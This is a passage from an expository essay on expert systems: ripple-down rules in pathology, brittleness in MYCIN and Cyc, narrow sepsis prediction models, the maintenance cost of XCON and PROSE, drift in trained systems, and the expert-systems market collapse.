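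The earlier case still gets its original comment because that patient doesn't meet the new condition. So the pathologist doesn't have to know the other rules, a requirement that MYCIN's experts had struggled to meet. A later version can attach several comments to one report. It prompts the pathologist for distinguishing features until the new rule excludes every stored case that should not receive the new comment.

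The first big test was PEIRS, which wrote comments on blood and other chemical tests at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. It went into service with about 200 rules and grew to about 2,000 as a pathologist added more without a knowledge engineer, although a programmer had set up the initial data. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them, with a pathologist checking the comments. The hospital stopped using PEIRS because its new information system couldn't exchange cases with it.

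The company Pacific Knowledge Systems then sold the method to other laboratories. Its customers were using more than 800 knowledge bases they had developed themselves, the largest with about 16,000 rules. One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Pathologists spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which adds up to at most about 100 hours, or two minutes a rule. PUFF's specialist spent up to 50 hours on 55 rules, or close to an hour each, not counting the engineers' time.

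The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of ripple-down rules. An exception usually contains less knowledge than one of PUFF's rules, and pathologists have already spotted what is wrong before they start to add one. But even if each of PUFF's rules were worth ten exceptions, ripple-down rules would have taken well under half as much of the expert's time.

Beamtree (2023), describing the same software, says that 12 laboratories ran 7.5 million reports from 2011 through 185 knowledge bases and sent out 85.4% of them without a manual check. This shows how far the laboratories trusted the system, but not how often its comments were right. Most of these figures also come from people with an interest in the product, including Compton, who has a small shareholding in Pacific Knowledge Systems. Still, pathologists probably wouldn't have kept adding rules for years to a system that didn't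 help them.

The bottleneck was therefore avoidable, at least in this kind of work. Pathology suits the method unusually well because the data are numbers in a fixed format, the answer is a short comment, and a specialist was already reading many of the reports. A treatment plan would be harder to correct one feature at a time because it has many connected parts. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) leaves open whether experts in other fields would keep adding rules in the same way.

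IBM researchers used ripple-down rules to clean up Indian street addresses and compared them with a commercial tool and two machine-learning methods. All of them did about equally well on addresses from the area that had supplied the training data, but the hand-written rules did much better on addresses from the whole country. Ripple-down rules may have spread slowly more because people were unfamiliar with them than because of technical limits. In all but one of the industrial uses Compton's group knew of, someone involved had worked with the method before.

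### What is left of the bottleneck

Most of the field chose to learn from data instead. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023) describes how this first shifted the bottleneck from writing rules to preparing data, and later removed part of it. Early machine learning needed people to describe the data in terms a program could use. For example, someone had to reduce a medical scan to entries such as "inflammation", and people often had to label each case with the right answer as well. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, removed much of this work by learning directly from images, sound and text. Large language models then picked up knowledge of thousands of subjects from existing writing, without anyone having to interview an expert for each one.

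These models can also do some of the knowledge engineer's job. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that they can translate between natural and formal languages, and that AI systems now extract structured information from scientific papers. These abilities speed up the drafting of rules and make the published literature a much better source than it was in the 1970s. They help less with knowledge that nobody has published. For example, a model would not have found PUFF's rules in textbooks, although it might have worked out something equivalent from patient records.

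Writing down expert knowledge is still hard for anyone who needs it in a form that people can inspect. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) argues that it is difficult to guarantee when and how a language model will use what it has learned. Robot planning would benefit from explicit knowledge about everyday tasks, but developers still build that knowledge separately for each project. Systems that identify false statements need a trusted body of facts, and without one they rely too heavily on human experts.

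Experts now spend more time judging answers than supplying rules. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system for mathematics doesn't need a mathematician to mark every answer. In medicine or law, someone qualified usually has to write the test cases or label the answers. Dhar notes that accurate labels can be slow and expensive to produce, and Weitz's problem recurs when two experts would label the same case differently. A company that builds a narrow medical system today can skip most of the interviews that MYCIN required, but it still needs specialists to test whether the system is right within its field. If the company also promises that the system will decline questions outside that field, it needs test cases for those too.

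Collecting corrections during ordinary work, as Compton's pathologists did, would reduce some of this work. But a ripple-down rule changes only the cases that reach it, whereas a neural network uses many of the same connections for different answers. Retraining it on one correction can change its answers to unrelated questions, so developers still have to rerun the old cases, as MYCIN's engineers did overnight.

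## Why did expert systems fail just outside their domain?

An expert system could hold hundreds of good rules and still give absurd advice on a case slightly different from the ones its builders planned for. AI researchers call this brittleness. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) described expert systems as brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't recognise their own limitations.

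### What a rule leaves out

A rule fires when the facts of a case match its conditions. The bacteroides rule checks three properties of the organism, but its advice is good only if other conditions also hold, such as that the laboratory tested the right patient's blood. These conditions aren't in the rule, so the inference engine doesn't check them. Bobrow and colleagues noted that expert systems of this type often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge.

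Douglas Lenat, who had trained at Stanford, explained the problem in a talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, with a rule like this one:

> If the doctor asks the patient "Do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, then the patient has X.

A rule that accepts what patients report works for headaches and stomach pains. But if a patient lies about a family history of insanity, the program gets the diagnosis wrong, and someone adds an exception for things a patient might lie about. Later failures lead to more exceptions. These exceptions aren't medical knowledge, which is one reason the expert left them out of the original rule. The program can't supply them either, because "doctor" and "patient" are only symbols that it matches against other symbols.

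McCarthy gave the example of cholera. MYCIN's builders designed it for blood infections and meningitis. If a user entered that a patient had the cholera bacterium in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy assumed the drug would kill the bacteria, but thought the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks ended, because the diarrhoea also needs treatment.

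MYCIN had only matched an organism to a drug. Detecting the problem would have required comparing how quickly the drug works with how quickly the disease kills, and MYCIN had no way to represent that comparison. According to McCarthy, the program could hold information about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about illness or death.

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the hypothetical example of a skin disease program that might diagnose a ten-year-old car with measles because it has rust spots. The program asks for the patient's age, whether there are spots on the body, and what colour they are. Truthful answers about a rusty car could be the same as those about a sick child. No rule requires the patient to be alive, because no dermatologist would think to mention it.

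### Wrong answers and missed boundaries

In both cases the program lacked the knowledge it needed and didn't detect that the case was outside its field. A program can have the first fault without the second. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, so the bacterium that causes it wasn't in the program's vocabulary. When a user entered a new bacterium like that one, MYCIN displayed "unrecognized response", so the physician found out immediately that it couldn't help.

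For safety, a program's failure to notice the limits of its domain matters more than its lack of knowledge beyond them. Declining a case mainly causes delay, provided that someone else can take over, but if the program answers anyway, the user has to spot the error without help. Recommending tetracycline for cholera is an especially hard error to spot because it is partly right.

In practice, users had to judge whether a program was usable in a given situation. McCarthy (1983) argued in *What is common sense and what programs need it* that people would have to do this until programs had some common sense. He asked experts whether it would be reasonable to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with home computers. Some said yes, if someone kept the medical knowledge up to date. Others said the program was nowhere near ready because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its abilities. McCarthy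 suspected that the second view partly reflected programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

McCarthy was probably right that a physician would catch MYCIN's cholera mistake. But the physician had that chance only because MYCIN recommended drugs and did not order them itself. A narrow domain is therefore a poor reason to give a system more autonomy, unless the system can also tell when a case is outside its domain.

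Out-of-scope detection means identifying cases outside a system's domain. MYCIN's vocabulary check was a crude version that caught unfamiliar words but missed familiar ones, such as "cholera", in unfamiliar situations. Builders could add rules, but only for problems they thought of. For example, a rule requiring the patient to be human would rule out the car, but not a child covered in red paint.

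### Cyc and the breadth hypothesis

Lenat wanted to fix brittleness by giving programs the general knowledge that experts leave unsaid. In 1984 he started Cyc at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The project's founding paper, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), named brittleness on unforeseen problems and the amount of labour required as the main obstacles to building large software.

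Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum set out the theory behind the project. An expert system, they wrote, operates on a high plateau of competence until it reaches the edge of its knowledge, and then falls off sharply. People reach an edge too, but their plateau is wider and their fall is gentler because they have layers of more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can use general knowledge of electronics, try what worked on the same company's other products, or switch the device off and on. Their **breadth hypothesis** holds that intelligent performance often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.

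Feigenbaum had spent the previous decade arguing for narrow, specific knowledge, and the two acknowledged how odd it looked to argue for breadth now. They still thought that most of a program's power came from expertise in its task, and that it needed broad knowledge for unexpected cases.

In his talk, Lenat showed how general knowledge could expose the gaps in the rule about patients' answers:

1. The person entering the rule explains its terms to the program. Asking a question in an interview, for instance, is a kind of communication.
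2. The program already holds general conditions for communication. The listener has to understand the speaker, and the speaker has to want to convey the information.
3. The program supposes that each condition is false. This produces a list of ways the rule could fail: the patient is lying, or the doctor has misunderstood the answer.
4. Moving up to still more general concepts produces less likely failures, such as that the doctor isn't really a doctor.

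Nobody had to anticipate lying. But the list of possibilities gets longer and stranger as the program goes on, so something still has to decide which ones are worth asking about.

To collect the general knowledge, Lenat's team worked through a desk encyclopedia, looking mainly for what the writer of each sentence had expected readers to know already. One article reported that Napoleon died on St Helena and that Wellington was saddened by the news. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon, but a program can infer this only if someone has entered the necessary background facts, such as that people live for one continuous stretch of time and must be alive to feel sad.

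Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated in 1987 that a useful knowledge base would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected the program to then learn mostly by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. By 1995 the project, Cyc, had used about 100 person-years, and its staff had entered roughly a million common-sense statements by hand (Lenat, 1995). A history of the project on neonvagabond.xyz puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, which is four times the predicted cost and ten times the predicted labour. Lenat kept predicting a breakthrough, but it never came. Cyc's company survived by selling its software, but all the known commercial uses relied on standard methods.

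### Why a store of facts was not enough

In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had objected to the plan. He argued that Lenat and Feigenbaum had gone straight from broad intuitions about intelligence to detailed engineering, skipping the difficult questions in between, such as how an entry in a knowledge base comes to mean anything and how its meaning depends on the situation. A printed encyclopedia works because its readers can already connect the words with the world. On this view, adding more entries would not give a program that ability.

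Thirty years later, Brachman and Levesque (2021), two veterans of knowledge representation research, reached a similar verdict in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*. They argued that Cyc's team had been right to try to supply the missing facts but had addressed only part of the problem. They compared programs like Cyc to calculators. A person picks the question, supplies the context and starts the program, which then draws a conclusion that it does not itself use. They suggested that people use common sense when something unusual interrupts a routine. AI research had not explained what triggers common sense or how it selects the relevant knowledge.

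This gap is a serious problem for Cyc as a cure for brittleness. Lenat hoped that programs would turn to general knowledge when their expert rules didn't work, but in the cholera case MYCIN's rules worked normally and nothing in the session indicated a problem. Even with all of Cyc's facts attached to MYCIN, something would have had to trigger a search of them. Lenat's method of listing possible failures could provide that trigger, but only if the program ran it routinely and could pick out the few failures worth checking.

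Cyc's record is strong evidence against writing down general knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence against the breadth hypothesis, because developers later found another way to get breadth. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum mocked researchers who hoped for an elegant shortcut, listing among those researchers' wishes "If only our neural net were big enough." Large language models, which are very big neural nets, have since acquired much of the knowledge that Cyc's staff tried to enter by hand.

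### The difficulty for scoped AI

If the breadth hypothesis is right, a strict domain limit meant to make an AI system safer also removes the general knowledge the system needs to cope with cases at the edge of its field.

Recognising that a case is outside a system's domain may take less knowledge than solving it. A program that diagnoses skin disease needs only a rule that cars aren't patients to reject a car, and needs no knowledge of car repair. Cases closer to the boundary are harder. To recognise that cholera needs more than an antibiotic, a program needs knowledge of how cholera kills, which is a good part of the knowledge needed to treat it. The cases a narrow system is most likely to mistake for ones within its domain are therefore those that take the most extra knowledge to detect.

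Combining narrow systems doesn't automatically solve this. Lenat and Feigenbaum considered linking hundreds of expert systems and concluded that it wouldn't work without a large shared body of common sense, because each system simplified the world in its own way. Their example was a program that schedules factory machines. If someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, people can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical scheduling program had only one fixed description of each machine, so it couldn't make that adjustment or explain it to another program. Drexler's services would face the same difficulty unless they shared general knowledge, and then each service would have knowledge well beyond its narrow task.

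A few domains are closed enough to avoid the problem. Brachman and Levesque accept that a chess program may not need common sense, because it deals only with a board and pieces. Medicine, law and driving aren't closed in this way. In those fields, a developer can leave the system's knowledge broad and rely on limits to its autonomy and access, or keep the system narrow and have a person or a general model check which cases reach it. But a general model brings back the breadth that the domain limit was supposed to remove.

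### A trained narrow system: predicting sepsis

Systems that learn from data don't depend on what an expert remembers to say, but they still depend on unstated assumptions, which come from their training records. A well-measured example is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its task, giving each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, was about as narrow as MYCIN's.

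In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients yet missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct.

These results differed from Epic's own partly because the researchers and Epic defined sepsis differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model may have been partly detecting that suspicion.

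Other hospitals got very different results. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

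Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals could adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through about 227,000 patient visits at four US health systems:

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
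|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the same score meant different things at different sites. With these thresholds, a patient who scored 20 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at the other three sites. The model tended to do better where sepsis started early and in the emergency department, and worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients.

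All four systems had adjusted the model before using it, so the study can't show how it would have done without the adjustment. The alerts may also have changed when doctors ordered tests and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so this could have made the model look more accurate. Even so, the differences between sites are large. The model's accuracy shifted outside its original setting, though it didn't fail outright as MYCIN did with cholera. A nurse couldn't have detected the shift from the score alone, so someone had to measure the model's accuracy at each hospital.

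The second version has one explicit boundary. Epic's tests had found that scores in a patient's first hour were unreliable unless a complete blood count was available, and Epic advised leaving them out. This hand-written rule for out-of-scope detection is easy to understand and apply, but it leaves some sepsis cases uncovered. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour and without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them before sepsis began. At Emory, the figure was about 10%.

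### General models on easy questions

If breadth reduces brittleness, general models should be less brittle than expert systems. A leading model today would be very unlikely to diagnose a car with measles. But *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that these models are still unreliable on some easy questions.

The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. They calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four attempts each, or 16 times in a row.

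On a single attempt, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. On the 16-answer test they averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable, since a model that was right 97% of the time and made mistakes at random would pass only about 61% of the groups of 16 answers. The real models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions.

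These figures overstate how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a set of mostly older models had got wrong. Individual human testers were right 90.8% of the time on the original question from each group, and nobody tested them on the variants. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which has little to do with a lack of common sense.

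Some of the other errors are closer to those of expert systems. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle, or accepted a false premise, when the question had changed a key detail. MYCIN similarly applied its usual treatment to cholera. Only 4% of the models' wrong responses lacked a definite answer. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The study didn't measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear whether hedging is a useful warning of error.

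Asking the same question several times would reveal some of the errors. About half of the shortfall on the 16-answer test came from questions that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so a user could notice the disagreement. The rest came from questions that the model got wrong all six times. If it gave the same wrong answer each time, repeating the question would only make that answer look more trustworthy.

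The general models also fail in a different pattern from expert systems. Lenat and Feigenbaum described expert systems' competence as a plateau with a cliff at its edge, while the general models have small gaps scattered throughout their competence. Among the top 12 models, most of the groups with any failure had just one problem question, and the model answered the other three correctly every time. Nobody could draw a domain limit that excludes gaps like these. A developer who restricts a general model to one field would keep any gaps inside that field and would have to find them by testing.

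## What did it cost to keep an expert system correct?

An expert system that was right when it went into service could be wrong a year later if nobody had updated its rules to match changes in its subject. XCON, which checked and completed orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, is the best-documented example. Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most of the systems it sold were unique, and it kept releasing new components.

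### How XCON grew

Digital's technical editors used to go through each order by hand, looking for missing parts and working out how everything would fit into the cabinets. Digital had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed. In *The Formative Years*, John McDermott (1981) describes how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program, at first called R1.

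The prototype took three person-months and could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had three times as many rules, because handling special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

| When | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | About 750 | Version that went into use in January 1980 |
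| June 1980 | About 500 | After a rewrite in a newer version of the language |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at all of Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1981 | About 1,000 | Digital's own staff take over |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Configures every VAX-11 computer made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital is writing a successor |

The 1980 rewrite of XCON took four person-months and removed about 300 of the 750 rules. Some had only checked whether a step was finished, some had worked around a limitation of the old language, and about 150 were redundant, too specific or needlessly complicated. So roughly 40% of the rules came from how the team had programmed XCON rather than from what Digital's computers required.

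The program then gained 350 rules in half a year, only about 100 of which filled gaps in what it already did. The rest let it do more, such as planning the floor layout of a computer room or following a particular customer's special requirements. One of the main reasons for building XCON was to add missing parts to orders automatically. But the assembly plants complained that they preferred to build what they could and ask the customer about the rest, so McDermott's team extended the program to configure incomplete orders both ways.

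Before XCON went into use, six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital expected it to get at least 90% of orders right soon afterwards. But from May to December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott attributed this to gaps in XCON's knowledge, which was still very incomplete because the system had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

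### Twelve changes a day

By 1987 XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That works out as:

6,200 × 0.5 = 3,100 changed rules a year

3,100 ÷ 250 working days ≈ 12 a day

A lower estimate of 40% a year gives about 10 changed rules a day. Both figures include each changed rule only once, so they are too low if some rules changed several times.

The number of engineers Digital needed to keep up depended on how long each change took. If an engineer could make and test a change in half a day, six engineers could handle 12 a day. If each change took two days, Digital would need about 25 engineers. Anything that made the rules harder to understand therefore raised the cost, even if Digital's products changed no faster. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) reports that XCON still performed satisfactorily but that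 maintaining it had become a "nightmare".

### Why each change got harder

McDermott had found new rules easy to add. Each rule stated the situations it applied to, and his team gave XCON two unplanned abilities with almost no change to the existing rules. But he warned that adding knowledge piece by piece would make the knowledge base convoluted and hard for people to follow, and he expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

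Engineers working on the Hubble Space Telescope had the same difficulty. They used a rule-based program, written in the same language as XCON, to turn astronomers' requests into detailed instructions for scheduling. Eight months after the program went into service, its original developer handed it over to someone who had barely worked on it. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) explain in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that the new maintainer could easily find similar rules to copy, but found it much harder to work out what else a new rule would affect.

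The rules affected one another through a shared store of facts. In the Hubble program, one rule recorded that two observations might be combined, and other rules acted on that record. If a maintainer added a rule that deleted the record in certain cases, the other rules could stop firing in those cases, even though nobody had edited them.

With n rules, there are up to n² such links. XCON grew about eightfold, from 750 to 6,200 rules, but the number of possible links grew 68-fold, from about 560,000 to 38 million. Most of these links wouldn't have existed, since a rule about cables has little to do with one about memory. Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed a tool to map the real links so that a maintainer could see which rules a change might affect, but they had not yet built it.

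When two rules applied and one had all the other's conditions plus at least one more, XCON's language selected the more specific rule. This made exceptions easy to write, but it also meant a maintainer could override an older rule without having read it.

Another problem was that XCON's rules mixed facts about the product with instructions about what to do next. Simplified, one of McDermott's rules comes out like this:

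> If the program is placing circuit boards, and the chosen board connects several terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then go to the step of checking for panel space.

The need for slots and panel space is a fact about the board, while the opening condition and the conclusion only control the order of work. If Digital wanted another program to check configurations that customers had drawn up themselves, it would have to write the same facts again in a different set of rules, then update every copy whenever the board changed. *The KB paradigm and its application to interactive configuration* (2016) identifies this duplication as a general weakness of rule-based configuration programs, along with their sensitivity to the order of rules.

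Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it. According to Yen and colleagues, one of the main difficulties had been that nobody had clearly specified what each rule was for. Digital's developers also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise, because the product line had become too complex for one person. In *RIME*, Judith Bachant (1988) presented the work as a step toward a tool for acquiring knowledge.

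An evaluation in 1987 compared how easy the old and new versions would be to maintain. The new version was still unfinished, so the evaluation could assess only RIME's potential, not how much time it saved in practice. The system kept growing. *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z* puts XCON at 17,000 rules and 31,000 components in 1989. The rule count is nearly three times the 1987 figure, though it may include related programs.

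### The staff and the savings

In 1980 Digital set up a group of 12 to look after XCON. The group had a manager, three people who collected data on components, five who maintained the rules and three who worked on how the plants used the program. Each rule maintainer needed about three months to become proficient in the language.

Stephen Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984) is an insider's account of the handover of XCON. Most of the group were engineers with no background in AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over maintenance. Polit considered XCON a success, but thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

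That cost grew when Digital built related systems. XSEL helped sales staff choose the main parts of a computer, such as the processor, memory and disk drives, and passed the order to XCON, which added the cabinets and cables. XSITE helped prepare the customer's building for the machine. XCON's maintainers had no time to look after XSEL too, so Digital had to train more people.

Digital eventually created a formal programme to train maintainers, not researchers. Each trainee took a 14-week course, then a nine-month apprenticeship at a university or in one of Digital's AI groups, so training one maintainer took about a year.

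Sources disagree about the savings. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, gives $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text reports Digital's claim that avoiding mistakes saved about $40 million a year. The two estimates may refer to different years or count different things. The course text also says the system cost "many millions of dollars" to develop.

Even the lower figure, $25 million, would have paid for 250 maintainers at $100,000 a year each, a generous assumption for the time. XCON was probably well worth its upkeep, but Digital could spread the work over nearly every computer it sold. A company with a similar rate of change and a hundredth of the savings could have afforded only two or three maintainers.

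### PROSE and a separate description of the product

*A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes PROSE, a program with a different design that AT&T Bell Laboratories built to configure telephone equipment. One product it configured was a switching system of up to nine tall frames that could cost over a million dollars and had perhaps 100,000 possible configurations. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, at close to 40–50% a year.

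PROSE's design was declarative, meaning that its knowledge base described what counted as a valid product and left the steps for finding one to other parts of the program. For example, one type of shelf has seven slots, which two kinds of circuit pack share. The knowledge base states this as a limit:

signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

If an engineer asks for two monitoring packs, the program infers that at most five signal packs will fit. If a customer submits a finished list with two monitoring packs and six signal packs, the program uses the same line to detect the mistake. Pricing, engineering and customer service had separate screens, but all three used this one description. When AT&T made sweeping changes to the switching system, developers updated the knowledge base and the changes appeared in all three.

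The knowledge base also had to be consistent. When a developer loaded a new description, the software compared it with the existing ones and often caught contradictions immediately. It couldn't check whether a consistent description was true, so product experts still reviewed the descriptions. Wright and colleagues report that experts from various engineering and business backgrounds could follow them with a little help.

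PROSE is good evidence that a better design makes changes easier, but it doesn't show by how much. Wright and colleagues, who developed it, give no figures for maintenance time and call it a moderately sized system. They also say the hardest part was outside their control. Marketing and engineering decided when a product changed, and the program had to be ready at the same time or nobody could use it to order the new version.

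### How much of the burden came from the rules?

Digital and AT&T designed their expert systems very differently, yet up to half of their product knowledge changed each year. That rate depended on the products and the market. The design affected how much work each change took, including how many places a maintainer had to edit and how much of the program they had to understand first.

XCON's problem reports from 1980 fell about evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, mistakes in typing the order, and false alarms from staff who had misunderstood the output. Reports were filed on 40% of orders, so each group accounts for about 8% of orders. Rules were therefore at fault in about 16% of orders, and component data or typing mistakes in another 16%. A clearer rule language would have helped engineers fix the rules but would have done little about the data and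 typing mistakes.

An expert system needs much less maintenance when its subject changes more slowly. The pathology laboratory with 3,000 ripple-down rules added an average of 375 a year, about an eighth of the number XCON's maintainers changed, and its pathologists spent little time on them. Part of the difference came from the ripple-down method, but new blood tests also appear less often than new computer parts.

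Later configuration programs mostly followed PROSE's approach. *Product Configuration in Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes a quick shift after XCON to designs that separate product knowledge from the problem-solving method. This separation hasn't made upkeep easy. *Recommender Systems for Configuration Knowledge Engineering*, also from 2021, still called the knowledge-engineering bottleneck a major challenge. Product knowledge changes often, and the people who maintain it have different expertise and goals.

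Limiting scoped AI to a narrow domain reduces how much knowledge developers must maintain, but not how quickly that knowledge goes out of date. It can even raise the share of knowledge that changes quickly. XCON covered little beyond one company's catalogue, and a catalogue changes much faster than the principles of electronics.

### Upkeep of trained systems

A system that learns from data has no rules to edit, but its training records go out of date in the same way. Drift is the loss of accuracy when the world changes after training. The inputs can change, as when a hospital starts treating older patients. The same inputs can also come to mean something different, as when doctors start routinely ordering a test they used to reserve for the very sick.

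XCON's maintainers usually had some warning, because Digital had decided to sell a new part. Drift often comes without warning, and the model keeps producing normal-looking scores. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first version of Epic's sepsis model because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alerts. That change was hard to miss, but a gradual one might go unnoticed unless someone regularly compared the scores with patients' outcomes.

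Correcting drift takes several steps:

1. **Detection.** The hospital or developer collects recent cases with reliable outcomes and measures the model's accuracy on them.
2. **Retraining.** The developer adjusts the model using newer records.
3. **Revalidation.** The developer tests the new version on cases it hasn't learned from, including types that the old version handled well.
4. **Resetting.** Each hospital checks whether its alert threshold still makes sense.

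Retraining a neural network is usually quicker than writing thousands of rules, but revalidation is harder to shorten. Retraining can change the network's answers on unrelated cases, so a maintainer can't pick out a small group of affected cases to test.

The model's successful alerts can also distort the records used to retrain it. Suppose an alert leads a nurse to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis. The record then shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model retrained on many such records may learn to give similar patients lower scores, so they would no longer trigger the alerts that had protected patients like them.

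Regulation used to add another delay. The maker of a medical device in the US generally needs fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 lets the agency approve some changes in advance, through a **predetermined change control plan**. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three things:

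- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for making and testing them, including the data and the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks

For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might get permission to retrain it for new models of scanner. The company could then release a retrained version without another application, as long as that version reached the agreed accuracy. Changes under a plan should also keep the device within its intended use, so the company couldn't use this plan to start detecting tumours. The plan makes upkeep easier while keeping the domain limit in place. Digital didn't need such a plan for XCON because no regulator controlled what XCON did.

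The plan saves paperwork and waiting, but the maker still has to anticipate the change, collect cases, have specialists label them and run the tests. New scanners are easier to plan for than a pandemic. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to detect drift.

Testing in one place may not be enough either. Even after local adjustment, Epic's second sepsis model needed a different alert threshold at each of the four health systems in the 2026 study to catch the same share of cases. If each of the hundreds of hospitals that adopted the first version had to check one update a year, a product that does a single job would need hundreds of local tests annually. Testing only on pooled national data would be cheaper, but an update could pass because it works well on average and still miss too many cases, or raise too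 many alerts, at a particular hospital.

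## Why did the industry collapse, and which systems lasted?

Most of the companies that sold expert-system technology shrank, changed business or closed, while many of their customers' systems stayed in use for years. Paul Harmon, who edited a trade newsletter for the industry, wrote in *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) that 1989 had been a good year for users but a confusing one for vendors. Accounts of the collapse are mostly about the vendors, whose troubles don't explain why any particular system fell out of use.

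### The forecast and the market

Gaines reproduces a 1985 forecast that the AI market would grow from $719 million that year to $4,245 million in 1990. The 1990 figure included $1,570 million for computers built for AI, the largest item, and $810 million for expert systems. Most of the rest was software for vision, language and speech. Gill (1995) noted in *Early Expert-Systems* that a market predicted to reach $4 billion had turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

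Harmon estimated what US vendors of expert-system tools earned, in millions of dollars:

| Source of income | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools for PCs and Macs | 11 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Mid-sized tools for PCs and workstations | 22.5 | 23.5 | 30 |
| Mainframe tools | 11 | 22 | 40 |
| Tools written in Lisp | 20 | 22.5 | 20 |
| Tools for one kind of problem | 3 | 6 | 12 |
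| Consulting | 20.3 | 24.2 | 32.6 |
| **Total** | **87.8** | **104.7** | **141.1** |

Harmon admitted that his method was less than scientific. He asked vendors and customers for figures and adjusted them until they were more or less consistent. He printed the 1990 total as 131.1, but his figures add up to 141.1. The research firm Ovum arrived at totals about twice as high.

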